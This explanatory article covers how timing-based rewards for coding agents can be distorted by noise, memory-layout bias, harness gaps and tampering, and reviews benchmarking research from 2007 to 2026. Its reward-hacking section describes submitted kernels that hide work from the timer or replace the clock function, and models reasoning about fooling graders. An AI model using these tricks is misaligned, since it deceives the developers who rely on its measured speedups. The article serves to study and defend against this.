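# Measurement noise and benchmark artifacts as hidden rewards for coding agents

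## How runtime becomes a reward, and why a timer can mislead

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write, run and revise programs. Developers at first scored these agents mainly on whether their programs passed tests, but many now also score how fast the programs run. Agents rewrite slow functions in large code bases, and they write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic inside AI models.

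Speed is harder to score than correctness. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that a test suite usually gives the same result every time, while runtime varies with the state of the machine. Some of that variation is random, but some favours one program over another for reasons unrelated to code quality. A process that trains or selects agents on runtime can end up favouring programs for those reasons.

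### The scoring loop

The harness is the code that runs a submitted program, checks its output and times it. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one for GPU kernels. Each task supplies a working reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the agent writes a replacement. The harness runs both programs on five random inputs of a prescribed size and compares the outputs. It also times both over repeated trials, measuring elapsed (wall-clock) time rather than counting instructions. The score is the speedup, the reference program's runtime divided by the replacement's. If the reference takes 100 milliseconds and the replacement 80, the speedup is 1.25.

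Speedup is the baseline's runtime divided by the new program's runtime, so slowing the baseline raises it just as improving the program does. PyTorch can run the reference code step by step or first pass it through an optimizing compiler. Ouyang and colleagues note that the compiled version is sometimes slower on small kernels because of fixed overhead, so the same kernel can be faster than one baseline and slower than the other. Benchmarks built on real code bases have two natural baselines, the unmodified code and the reference patch, which is a human expert's change to that code.

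Developers use the resulting number in three ways. One is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces programs, each program earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded programs become more likely. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, give zero to a kernel that fails to compile or produces wrong output. A correct kernel earns

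reward = σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A kernel that matches the baseline earns about 0.55, a speedup of 1.25 earns 0.61, and a speedup of 2 earns 0.77. A speedup of 10 earns nearly 1, whether or not it is real. This score is a runtime reward, which is more fragile than a pass/fail reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that small measurement problems can overwhelm the signal once it depends on timing.

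A search can use the same kind of number to improve a program without changing the model. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system in which an agent spends days revising a single kernel. The system scores each candidate by throughput, the amount of arithmetic per second, which is inversely proportional to runtime for a fixed task. Incorrect candidates score zero. The system adds a new version to the record only if it is correct and scores at least as well as the best version so far. Each accepted score therefore becomes the minimum for the next candidate, even if that score was too high by luck.

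Finally, leaderboards use runtime. KernelBench ranks models by the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold p. With p set to 1, speedups of 1.01 and 3 count equally, and a timing error of one or two percent can turn a failure into a success.

### Why the same program takes different times

A processor computes much faster than main memory can supply data, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to its cores. The processor waits less on a second run over the same data because much of what it needs is already in the caches. First runs also include one-time work such as loading libraries, reserving memory and compiling code on first use. The usual remedy is for the harness to warm up the program by running it a few times before starting the timer. Tehrani and colleagues do this before taking five timed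 runs of each reference program.

Warming up a program before timing it also changes what the benchmark measures. Timing with a full cache is fair for a kernel that runs thousands of times in a row, but it makes a program that someone calls once an hour look faster than it is in normal use. Very short tests have the opposite problem and make a long-running program look too slow. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* (2014) mentions a web-server benchmark that finished in 47 milliseconds, so it probably timed little except the server starting up and shutting down.

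A program's speed also depends on where its code and data sit in memory. Caches fetch memory in fixed blocks, commonly of 64 bytes, so a piece of data that could fit in one block takes two transfers instead of one if it crosses a boundary. The position of data or code relative to these boundaries is called its alignment. A block's address also determines where in the cache it can go, so two heavily used blocks can repeatedly displace each other while other parts of the cache sit unused. The same effects apply to instructions. For example, a short loop may fit in one block or spill into the next. A program's memory layout is the set of addresses of its code, stack and heap data, where the stack and heap are the two regions in which a running program keeps its data. Seemingly irrelevant changes, even a longer user name on the machine, can shift this layout, and experiments from 2009 found the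 effect large enough to reverse the result of a comparison.

Clock frequency also varies. Many processors run above their normal speed while they are cool and slow down as they heat up. Bakhvalov (2019) describes two consecutive runs on a cold processor in which the first may get the boost and the second does not. A program that runs second therefore benefits from the cache but is slowed by the lower clock frequency, and the net effect depends on the program.

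Other work on the machine competes for cores, caches and access to memory. Google's *Reducing Variance*, a guide to steadier benchmark results, lists cache effects from code running on other cores among the causes of variation, along with memory that is farther from some cores than from others. In *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, Melis (2026) groups all such influences together as a hidden state that nobody fully observes or controls. His examples include the room's thermostat, whose cycle can affect runtime by changing the processor's temperature.

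Melis concludes that absolute runtimes are unreliable and that programmers should compare programs within one experiment. If a disturbance adds the same amount to both runtimes, the faster program still has the shorter time. This is a good reason to time the baseline and the new program side by side, and to distrust a baseline time from last week or another machine. But not every disturbance affects both programs equally. A warm room may well do so, but a favorable memory layout helps only the program that has it.

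### Four sources of a false gain

Suppose a baseline and a new program each take 100 milliseconds on average in real use, so the correct speedup is 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the harness has the baseline's time exactly right. Any reported speedup above 1 is then a false gain, which can come from random noise, setup bias, a harness gap or tampering.

*Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives a formula in which an observed value equals the true value plus or minus some random error (noise) and some systematic error (bias).

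Random noise, or measurement noise, is the variation between repeated runs of the same program in the same setup. The setup is everything around the program during a measurement, including the machine, its settings, the state of the cache, the inputs and the order of runs. Suppose the old and new programs both average 100 milliseconds, and the new program's runs have a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. A single run of the new program can easily take 95 milliseconds, which gives a speedup of 1.05 over the old program's average with no real improvement. Averaging independent runs reduces this error. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, to 1 millisecond after 25 runs and 0.1 milliseconds after 2,500.

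Setup bias, or measurement bias, is a repeatable error in which the test setup favours one program. Suppose the new program's memory layout suits the test machine and saves 4 milliseconds on every run. Its average settles at 96 milliseconds instead of 100, and the harness measures a speedup of 1.04. Under the reward formula above, the program earns 0.56, where a tie would earn 0.55. Averaging 2,500 runs makes the measurement more precise but does not remove the bias.

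Steady timings can still be wrong. The LLVM compiler project's *Benchmarking tips* lists settings that should bring variation below 0.1 percent, but cautions that low noise is "required, but not sufficient" because it does not exclude bias. For example, operating systems normally place a program at random addresses as a security measure, and the guide advises turning this off. Runs then agree more closely, partly because their addresses no longer differ, but any advantage the fixed addresses give one program is now present in every run. Musings on computer systems' *Performance engineering requires stable benchmarks* (2020) notes that no number of re-runs averages out a deterministic layout effect. Averaging works only over versions of the program with different layouts.

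A harness gap occurs when the harness runs exactly as written but does not measure everything its designers meant it to measure. For example, the main processor hands work to the graphics processor (GPU) and carries on without waiting for it, so a timer that stops too early records only part of the job. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, caught submissions that placed work in a separate queue that the timer did not record. In the running example, a harness with this gap might report 60 milliseconds for a program that still needs 100. Gaps also occur when the output check tries too few inputs to expose a shortcut, or when every test uses the same input size and the program is fast only at that size.

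Tampering means that the submitted program changes the harness itself. It might replace the function that reads the clock with one that returns a small number, and the reported runtime could then be 1 millisecond or anything else. *SOL-ExecBench* also caught this. The distinction between a gap and tampering follows one in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which separates exploiting a badly specified reward from interfering with the process that computes it. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. A gap requires a more complete measurement, but that helps little if the program can overwrite the result, so tampering requires isolating the program from the code that evaluates it.

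Of these four, only random noise shrinks with repetition. Setup bias and harness gaps show up when someone changes the conditions, such as by using another machine, another layout, another input size, or a timer that waits for all the work to finish. A benchmark artifact is a measured gain that comes from how the test works and disappears under a fair change of conditions.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task better. A kernel that hides work from the timer or rewrites the clock is a clear case. Setup bias is less clear, because a single program can benefit from a favourable layout by accident. But if training or search starts to prefer programs because they suit the test setup, the bias has become a way of scoring well.

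None of this requires intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential paper on the problem, notes that from the agent's point of view an exploit is "not a bug" but how its environment works. One of its examples involves no agent in the ordinary sense. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to develop a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm had no way to represent a plan to cheat, yet it produced a radio that scored well by picking up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

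The same can happen with a timer. If one of the many kernels a model produces leaves some work outside the timed region, it can earn a high reward, and training then makes similar kernels more likely. The model doesn't need to know that a timer exists. Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that simple learning systems found such behaviour "more or less by accident", but that many recent cases look deliberate, with models reasoning in writing about how to fool the grader. The problem can also arise outside reinforcement learning. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way*, from a collection of 26 cases, that it can arise in any system that maximizes an objective, which would include a search over programs with a fixed model.

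Dharna and colleagues also distinguish a flawed objective from a sound objective in an environment with loopholes. Runtime rewards mostly have the second problem, because designers do want fast programs and the weakness is usually in how speed is measured. Not every surprising speedup is suspect, however. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes the difficulty of ruling out loopholes without ruling out creative solutions, such as AlphaGo's unconventional move 37, which startled Go players in 2016. Caches pose a small version of this problem. A kernel may be fast because it is well engineered to keep its data in the cache while it runs, or only because the harness left its inputs there from the previous trial. A single timing can be the same in both cases, and one way to tell them apart is to empty the cache between trials and measure again.

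## Environment size and link order: the 2009 experiments

Researchers who publish runtime comparisons usually describe the processor, operating system and compiler, but rarely the total size of the environment variables or the order in which the linker joins a program's files. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) found that changing either of these could turn a speedup into a slowdown on the same machine with the same source code.

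### Does -O3 beat -O2?

Mytkowicz and colleagues asked whether programs run faster when the C compiler gcc compiles them at optimization level -O3, which adds further optimizations to those of -O2. They used -O2 as the baseline, so a speedup above 1 means that -O3 helps. They chose this question mainly as a typical case of timing a system with and without some optimization, which systems researchers do routinely.

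The 2009 experiments used the 12 C programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite. Nine do mainly integer work, including a Perl interpreter (perlbench), a compression program (bzip2) and a chess program (sjeng). The other three do floating-point work, and one of them, lbm, simulates fluids. The programs' average runtimes ranged from 1.3 to 175 seconds. Each program ran 5,940 times, which took 12 days for sjeng alone.

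Most of the measurements come from a workstation with an Intel Core 2, a current processor at the time. The team repeated part of the work on an older Pentium 4 and on m5, a processor simulator. Intel does not publish the full details of its designs, but m5's source code is open, so the researchers could look up why a program ran slowly on it.

The researchers followed the good practice of the time. They removed every environment variable they could do without, kept the machines nearly idle, used only local disks and repeated each measurement. They counted processor cycles with a small library that loads when the program starts, so they did not have to recompile anything. They also turned off the random placement of the stack, which the LLVM guide also recommends.

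The team then varied environment size and link order. Environment variables are named pieces of text, such as the user's name and home directory, that the operating system passes to every program when it starts. The team increased their total size by lengthening a dummy variable that the test programs never used. To build a program, the compiler turns each source file into an object file, and as the last step the linker joins the object files in the order it receives them. Changing that order moves the program's code and data to different addresses without changing what the program does.

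### A loop that depends on an unused variable

The most extreme result came from a short C program that the team wrote for the purpose. Its loop runs 65,536 times, adding 1 to each of three variables every time. The researchers compiled it without optimization because an optimizing compiler would delete a loop whose results are never used. As they lengthened the dummy environment variable, the runtime frequently changed by about 33 percent and once by almost 300 percent. The plotted runtimes lie between roughly 600,000 and 1.6 million cycles, so the 300 percent figure probably means that the slowest setting took nearly three times as long as the fastest.

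The operating system loads the environment into memory before the program's stack, so a longer environment moves the stack's starting address. The small program's local variables are on the stack and move with it. These are the loop counter and inc, which holds the number the program adds to i, j and k. Because i, j and k are static variables with fixed addresses outside the stack, a longer environment changes their distance from inc.

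This distance matters because processors do not always perform memory operations in order. A load reads a value from memory and a store writes one. To save time, a processor starts a load before earlier stores have finished, provided that the load does not need what those stores are writing. To check this quickly, it compares only part of each address. On many Intel processors that part is the last 12 bits, which are identical for any two addresses 4,096 bytes apart, such as 5,000 and 9,096. When a load and an earlier store use different addresses that match in these bits, the processor delays the load unnecessarily, which engineers call 4K aliasing.

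In the small loop, the program stores a new value in i and then immediately loads inc for the next addition. If the two addresses end in the same 12 bits, the load has to wait, and this happens on all 65,536 passes. As the environment grows, the stack moves, and the addresses match this way about once every 4,096 bytes. The experiment covered about that range, which would fit the single large jump in runtime.

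Mytkowicz and colleagues did not trace the small loop this far, but they did look for the hardware cause in perlbench by comparing the environment sizes that gave the fastest and slowest runs. The Core 2 can count 340 kinds of internal event, and 42 of the counts differed by more than 25 percent between the two sizes. The number of loads that the processor had blocked, for reasons that include earlier stores, stood out with a tenfold increase, and the team called this the probable cause. To confirm it, they would have had to link the blocked loads to particular stack variables, which was not possible for this event on the Core 2. A master's thesis, *Analyzing Contextual Bias of Program Execution on Modern CPUs* (2013), later identified 4K aliasing as a source of such bias on Ivy Bridge, an Intel design from 2012.

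### Link order

The results for the SPEC programs are stronger evidence about ordinary software than those for the loop, which was built to be fragile. The team linked perlbench in 33 orders, comprising the default order, alphabetical order and 31 random ones. For each order they made five runs with -O2 and five with -O3. The speedup of -O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10, though elsewhere the paper gives a slightly narrower range, from a 7 percent slowdown to an 8 percent speedup. Link order alone could therefore determine whether a researcher concluded that -O3 helps or harms perlbench. Some random orders also gave a higher speedup than both the default and alphabetical orders, so anyone who tries enough builds can find one that makes -O3 look better than it does in either of those orders.

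On the Core 2, five of the 12 programs had speedups above 1 with some link orders and below 1 with others. The same was true of all nine integer programs on the Pentium 4, where the team did not test the other three. In the simulator, the speedup for bzip2 also varied with link order, between 0.8 and 1.1.

In the simulator, most of bzip2's performance depended on whether link order placed one heavily used loop within a single cache block. If it did, the simulated processor kept the whole loop in its instruction queue and stopped fetching it from the cache. The Core 2 has a similar feature, the loop stream detector, but the team could not show that it was responsible for the effect on that processor, because Intel had not fully described it and provided no counter for it or way to turn it off. The 2013 thesis found that the limits of this detector also affect runtimes on Ivy Bridge.

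### Environment size

In the environment experiment, the team started with an empty environment and added 63 bytes at a time, up to about 4,000. The speedup of -O3 for perlbench rose and fell between 0.91 and 1.07 with no steady trend. Lbm had the widest range, from 0.88 to 1.09, which means -O3 made it anywhere from 12 percent slower to 9 percent faster depending on the length of environment text that the program never reads.

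These are the extremes, and most programs' speedups varied much less. The table gives Mytkowicz and colleagues' results for both experiments. The spread is the gap between a program's highest and lowest speedup, and the median is the value for the middle program.

| What varied | Compiler and processor | Programs with speedups on both sides of 1 | Median spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link order | gcc, Core 2 | 5 of 12 | 0.02 |
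| Link order | gcc, Pentium 4 | 9 of 9 | 0.08 |
| Link order | Intel's compiler, Core 2 | 10 of 12 | 0.03 |
| Environment size | gcc, Core 2 | 4 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Environment size | gcc, Pentium 4 | 6 of 9 | 0.04 |
| Environment size | Intel's compiler, Core 2 | 6 of 12 | 0.006 |

On the Core 2, the median spread was one or two percent, about as large as the gain from -O3 often was, so it could change whether -O3 appeared to help for many programs. A spread that small would not matter for a change that doubles a program's speed. The effect also varied between programs, and a tester who tried only one could not know beforehand whether it would behave like a typical program or like lbm.

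The rows for Intel's compiler come from a test of whether gcc was causing the bias. Intel knows which addresses work best on its processors and may not tell outsiders, so the team suspected that the bias arose because gcc's developers lacked this information. They expected Intel's own compiler to show little bias, but it showed about as much as gcc. When they varied the link order, the speedup ranged from below 1 to above 1 for 10 of the 12 programs, more than with gcc.

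### Precise, repeatable and wrong

Measurement noise cannot explain these results. Each point in the perlbench experiments was an average over repeated runs, and the 95 percent confidence intervals were tight. These intervals describe how far the average might move if someone repeated the runs in the same setup. Repeating the runs in an environment that slows perlbench would produce the same slowdown, with equally tight intervals.

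The team also did not find a safe setting to recommend. They plotted perlbench's runtime on the Pentium 4 against its runtime on the Core 2 for each link order, and the best order for one processor was not the best for the other. The same was true of environment size. They point out that this matters to companies that ship software already linked, because an order tuned on the company's machine may not help on the customer's.

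Many researchers relied instead on averaging over a whole suite of programs, hoping that good and bad luck would cancel out. Mytkowicz and colleagues tested this by calculating the average speedup of all their programs in each of 66 setups with different memory layouts. The average varied by 7 percent between setups. They concluded that SPEC's C programs are not diverse enough to cancel the bias, though a better suite might be.

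Python developers ran into the same problem in ordinary work. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *External sources of noise changing call_simple "performance"*, one developer reported that rerunning a benchmark by hand gave different numbers from the automatic harness. The harness started Python with an empty environment, unlike the developer's terminal. The language settings, the length of the command line and the current directory also affected the results. One proposal was to keep all of these fixed when comparing two versions, but this would not remove any bias caused by the fixed setup.

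### Setup randomization

Timing a program thousands of times in one setup shows only how it performs in that setup, so the first remedy of Mytkowicz and colleagues was to sample many setups. For perlbench, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, which gave 484 setups, and ran the program three times in each at both optimization levels. They compared the two groups of runtimes with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The estimated speedup from -O3 was 1.007 ± 0.003, or about 0.7 percent. The runtimes ranged from about 1.5 to 1.85 billion cycles, a spread of more than 20 percent.

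A short formula shows why this works. Let B be the variance of the bias from one setup to another, and N the variance of the noise from one run to another. With S independently chosen setups and R runs in each, the average has the variance

B/S + N/(S × R).

More runs per setup reduce only the noise, not the bias. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 4 percent across setups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 percent between runs. With 1,452 runs in a single setup, the typical error is still 4 percent. Spreading those runs over 484 independent setups reduces it to less than 0.2 percent.

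The 484 setups were not fully independent because they contained only 22 different link orders, so the bias from link order averages out over 22 cases instead of 484. An ordinary t-test does not account for this, and the published ±0.003 is probably too narrow if it is meant to apply to all possible link orders. The broader result, that -O3 has a small effect on perlbench, does not depend on the exact interval.

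The estimate already appeared, with the same 484 setups and the same value of 1.007, in the team's technical report from the year before, *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis* (Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues, 2008). The team called it a slowdown there, but they had divided the -O2 runtime by the -O3 runtime, so a value above 1 means that -O3 is faster. The 2009 paper describes it that way.

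Setup randomization covers only the factors that the tester thinks of varying. A study that randomizes link order and environment size may still be biased by, say, room temperature. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) reports that even identifier names in source code have affected runtime, and many other such factors probably remain undiscovered. Because nobody can hold an unknown factor fixed, the paper recommends randomizing the build as well and repeating the experiment at several levels, with new builds in addition to new runs.

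### Causal analysis

The second remedy is to keep the biased data and test the explanation drawn from them. If X is supposed to cause Y, the tester changes X while disturbing as little else as possible, then measures again to see whether Y changes as expected.

Mytkowicz and colleagues tested their explanation for the effect of environment size, which was that a larger environment moves the stack and that moving the stack changes the speedup. Adding bytes to the environment shifted the stack variables by the same number of bytes, apart from rounding, which confirmed the first part. To test the second, they made the stack start at the same address for every environment size up to 4,096 bytes. If the stack's position was the cause, environment size should then have no effect on the speedup, and it had none for 11 of the 12 programs.

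The exception was perlbench, whose speedup still changed. The team looked for another cause and found that perlbench copies its environment into the heap when it starts, so a larger environment also shifts the data there. When they held the start of the heap constant too, most of the remaining effect disappeared.

In the 2008 report, the team was counting hardware events, such as cache misses, and noticed that counting more kinds of event changed the runtime of h264ref, a video encoder, by up to 20 percent. The cause was the size of the environment. The team used environment variables to tell the measuring library which events to count, so every additional event made the environment longer. When they padded these variables to a constant length, the effect vanished, which showed that measuring itself was not disturbing the program, although that had been the natural explanation. On the Pentium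 4, environment size alone could move the -O3 speedup of h264ref from 0.99 to 1.21.

Gambhir's blog post *the 048 ns ghost how code alignment broke our dispatch benchmarks* gives a more recent example. A small test of function calls ran faster when compiled with gcc 13 than with gcc 11. Gcc 13 does produce better code for the loop, with one fewer memory access on each pass, but this accounted for almost none of the difference in speed. When Gambhir set both compilers to start every function at a multiple of 64 bytes, the times became 2.40 and 2.39 nanoseconds.

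Randomization takes machine time. Causal analysis takes knowledge and patience, because someone has to suspect the right cause and then find a way to change it. Changing the loop stream detector was impossible.

### How published research dealt with the bias

Mytkowicz and colleagues reviewed 133 papers from four selective computer-science conferences held in 2007 and 2008 to see whether other researchers allowed for such effects. Of these, 88 had a section on experimental evaluation. None of the 88 dealt adequately with measurement bias or mentioned environment size or link order, though 83 did use more than one program or input. Thirty-six used simulators, but the m5 results show that simulators do not protect against this bias.

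The 88 surveyed papers claimed a median speedup of 10 percent. "Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!" argues that the bias it measured could easily obscure a gain of that size. This is clearly right for a single sensitive program such as lbm, but it seems too strong for an average over a suite. The suite average in the paper's own test varied by 7 percent between the most and least favorable setups, so a true 10 percent gain would usually still look like a gain, though its size would be uncertain. Claims of 3 or 4 percent are more doubtful. The survey also does not show that any of the 88 papers reached a false conclusion, because nobody reran their experiments in other setups.

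Researchers were slow to change their practice. *DataMill* (Born de Oliveira, Petkovich and colleagues, 2013) surveyed papers from six conferences held in the following years. The share that checked an experiment by repeating it under different conditions ranged from zero at one conference to 42 percent at another.

### Results on newer processors

*DataMill* also contains the closest thing to a replication. The system is a shared network of test machines that automatically varies link order, environment size and other settings. Born de Oliveira and colleagues ran perlbench 15 times in each condition on seven machines, using three link orders with Linux's address randomization both on and off. Link order changed the runtime on most of the machines, though the effect was minor on one Pentium 4.

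Address randomization shuffles the memory layout at each start and was expected to cancel the effect of link order, but it did so on only one machine. This is probably because it moves whole regions of memory without changing the order in which the linker placed the functions inside the program. Leaving address randomization on in a harness is therefore not enough to randomize the setup properly.

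The same researchers also timed two compression programs, XZ and bzip2, on seven machines, including a Core i7, a Core i5 and a small ARM board. Neither link order nor address randomization made a significant difference, and bzip2 compressed faster on every machine. The bias depends on the program, and it matters little when the gap between two programs is large.

They also found a bias that nobody had introduced on purpose. They ran a network benchmark on a single disconnected machine in 72 one-hour blocks, restarting it before each one. In two of the blocks, the average performance was about 10 percent better than usual, although nothing else had changed. Each block contained 330 measurements, so a developer who ran only one of those two blocks would have got a wrong result despite having plenty of data.

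Even rebuilding the same program can change its speed. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* describes ten builds of one Java virtual machine, made from the same source in 2012, whose speed differed by up to 7 percent on one benchmark. The cause was a bug in the step that arranges code in memory, and it had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

The evidence is thinner for recent processors. No one appears to have repeated the full 2009 design on them, with dozens of link orders and environment sizes across a whole suite. The available evidence comes from checks that researchers made while studying something else. *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers* (2025) covers two Intel core designs from 2021, Golden Cove and Gracemont, and reports that adding code that never ran changed the test programs' runtimes by up to 5 percent in either direction. For their main comparison,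 the researchers used a single compiled program and switched the optimizations on and off with an environment variable that was always one character long, so that the stack stayed in the same place.

*DeTRAP* (2024), a study of a security technique for RISC-V processors, found bias at least ten times as large as noise. Changes in memory layout shifted performance by 1 percent or more, while repeated runs differed by less than 0.1 percent. The researchers built each program in 100 layouts, with and without the protection, and compared the fastest build of each kind. This is fair to both sides because each gets the same number of attempts. Unlike setup randomization, however, it compares the best cases, and an ordinary build has only an average chance of getting a good layout.

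These figures suggest that layout still changes the performance of typical programs by between one and five percent, about as much as for the median program in 2009. The comparison is inexact because the newer studies report changes in runtime, while the 2009 table reports changes in the ratio of two runtimes. Larger effects also persisted after the Pentium 4. The 2013 thesis reports a performance gain of more than 30 percent in one routine of ATLAS, a heavily optimized linear algebra library, just from avoiding address conflicts. The thesis also disagrees with the 2009 paper about predictability, describing the bias as "not completely unpredictable" to someone who knows the mechanisms. A programmer or an automatic search could therefore aim for a favourable layout.

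Some tools now apply part of the 2009 advice by default. Since version 1.10.0, the command-line benchmarking tool hyperfine has set an extra environment variable to randomize memory layout (*CHANGELOG.md*). This moves the stack but leaves the program's code where the linker put it. Curtsinger and Berger's *STABILIZER* (2013) randomized the layout of the code and heap as well as the stack while the program was running.

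## Randomizing memory layout during a run: Stabilizer and the statistics of timing

Setup randomization needs a new link order or environment size for every sample and covers only known factors. Curtsinger and Berger built Stabilizer to sample many memory layouts within a single run. In their tests, changing the link order alone slowed a program by as much as 57 percent.

### How Stabilizer moves a running program

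Stabilizer consists of an extra compiler step, which prepares the program, and a library that moves parts of the program while it runs.

Stabilizer moves code one function at a time. At startup, its library overwrites the beginning of every function with a trap, an instruction that interrupts the program. When the program first calls a function, the trap transfers control to the library, which copies the function to a random address and replaces the trap with a jump to the copy. Next to the copy, the library writes a table of addresses so that the function can reach the other functions and global variables it uses. Every 500 milliseconds, a timer sets the traps again, and each function moves to a new address the next time the program calls it. The library frees an old copy only when no unfinished call has to return to it.

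Each function call gets a frame on the stack, which is a block of memory for its local variables. Stabilizer leaves a random gap of up to 4,096 bytes between frames and draws new gap sizes each time it moves the code. These gaps change the distances between frames as well as their positions, whereas longer environment variables only shift the whole stack.

For the heap, Stabilizer keeps 256 free blocks of each size in shuffled order and gives the program a random one whenever it requests memory. Stabilizer can't move a block already in use, because C and C++ programs may have stored its address. The heap layout therefore keeps changing only in programs that regularly release memory and request more.

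### Why the runtimes become normal

A program that runs for a minute goes through about 120 code layouts, and its total runtime is the sum of the times it spends in each. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random quantities approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whatever their individual distributions, as long as the sum isn't dominated by a few of them. Fast and slow layouts also partly cancel out. If layouts change a program's speed with a standard deviation of 4 percent, the average over 120 of them has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percent.

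Curtsinger and Berger consider 30 layouts typically sufficient, and a run needs 15 seconds to go through that many at the default interval of half a second. A program that finishes in half a second gets about one layout per run, so a tester still has to run it many times.

To check the theory, they ran 18 SPEC programs 30 times each with the layout randomized once at the start, and 30 times each with repeated randomization. They then used the Shapiro-Wilk test to check whether each program's runtimes departed from a normal distribution. Five programs failed the test with one-time randomization, and two failed with repeated randomization. Repeated randomization made runtimes significantly less variable for eight programs and more variable for two. With 30 runs, the test can detect only fairly large departures, so passing it does not prove that a program's runtimes are normally distributed.

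When runtimes are normally distributed, the t-test can be used to compare two versions of one program. To evaluate a change across a whole benchmark suite, Curtsinger and Berger use analysis of variance (ANOVA), which separates the effect of the change from differences between programs and from random variation between runs. Both tests usually need fewer runs to detect a given difference than tests that assume nothing about the distribution.

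Stabilizer slows programs by a median of 6.7 percent, and four of the 18 by more than 30 percent, mainly because it spreads their code and data over more memory. Its designers argue that this does not affect comparisons, since both versions are slowed equally. That is reasonable for most changes, but randomization would undo a change that works by placing code or data close together. In such cases, the tester can switch off one kind of randomization, such as stack randomization when testing a new stack layout.

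### -O3 against -O2 again

Curtsinger and Berger used Stabilizer to test whether -O3 makes programs faster than -O2 in LLVM, a question asked in 2009 about a different compiler. Tested individually, nine of the 18 programs ran at significantly different speeds with -O3 than with -O2, and three of them were slower with -O3. The ANOVA across all 18 programs gave a p-value of 0.264, which means that if -O3 had no overall effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 26 percent of the time. They concluded that the effect of -O3 over -O2 is "indistinguishable from random noise".

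This wording overstates the result. The published p-values match a test that treats the 18 programs as the sample, so it compares the average effect of -O3 with the variation in that effect across programs, not with timing noise. -O3 changed the speed of several programs, but not consistently enough to establish a gain for the suite. The same test gave a p-value of 0.09 for -O2 against -O1, also above the usual 0.05 threshold, even though 17 of the 18 programs changed significantly. With so few programs, the test can detect only large or very consistent effects.

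### What random layouts miss

Stabilizer randomizes the part of an address that determines where a block goes in the cache, but not the lowest bits, because changing them would misalign data. A short loop that crosses the boundary between two cache blocks will therefore probably cross it in every layout, and an effect like the one in the simulated bzip2 would not average out. Stabilizer also can't break up large arrays or randomize memory that a program manages itself. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* questions whether anyone can know that randomization has caught every source of bias.

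In *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, Kalibera and Jones (2013) object for a different reason, that Stabilizer may introduce far more variation than real systems have. They instead modified gcc to shuffle the order of functions in each build, which adds no work while the program runs. They also repeated the link-order experiment with SPEC's small "training" inputs, which the 2009 team had used to save time, and confirmed that link order mattered. But with the full-size inputs, the runtimes of 30 shuffled builds varied by only 1.7 percent for one program, 1.6 percent for another and less than 1 percent for the other ten. The 2009 figures may therefore overstate the effect on long runs.

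Shuffling functions also changed the average speed. Compared with the compiler's normal order, mcf ran 6.8 percent slower and xalancbmk 3.3 percent slower. An average over random layouts can therefore differ from the speed of the build that users receive. Randomization is also not always suitable. *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers* did not use it because the paper's optimizations rewrite the program's machine code as it runs. Instead, it repeated each measurement 50 times in one fixed layout.

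### Repeating launches

Layout is not the only thing that can differ between launches. A Java program runs on a virtual machine, which watches the program and compiles the parts that run often into machine code. This is just-in-time (JIT) compilation. Small timing differences affect which parts the virtual machine compiles, so one launch can stay faster than another however long both run. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout (2007), in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation*, therefore recommend launching the program repeatedly and reporting a confidence interval for the average:

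x̄ ± t × s/√n.

Here x̄ is the average over n launches, s is their standard deviation, and t is a value from a statistical table, about 2 for 30 launches and 95 percent confidence. If a tester repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true average. To compare two programs, the tester calculates an interval for the difference between their averages, replacing s/√n with √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). If the interval includes zero, the data do not establish a difference. As in the 2009 experiments, the interval does not account for a bias that all the launches share.

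Only four of the 50 Java papers that Georges and colleagues surveyed gave confidence intervals. Six years later, Kalibera and Jones found that 71 of 90 papers reporting runtimes gave no measure of variation.

### Where to spend the repetitions

A tester can repeat a measurement by running the same task again within one launch, by launching the program again, or by rebuilding it. Kalibera and Jones show that repetition is essential at the highest of these levels that causes variation. If builds differ, the experiment needs several builds. Repeating at the lower levels only saves time, and a small trial experiment shows how much of it is worthwhile. For tasks within launches, the best number per launch is

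r = √[(cost of a launch ÷ cost of a task) × (variance between tasks ÷ variance between launches)],

rounded up. The cost of a launch includes warming up the program. They applied this to DaCapo, a suite of Java benchmarks. For the text-search program lusearch, launches differed by about 30 percent and tasks within a launch by only 3 percent, so the formula gives one task per launch. The program needed about 139 launches for an interval of ±5 percent. The opposite was true of bloat, whose tasks varied by 14 percent and its launches by less than 3 percent, and the best number was ten tasks per launch.

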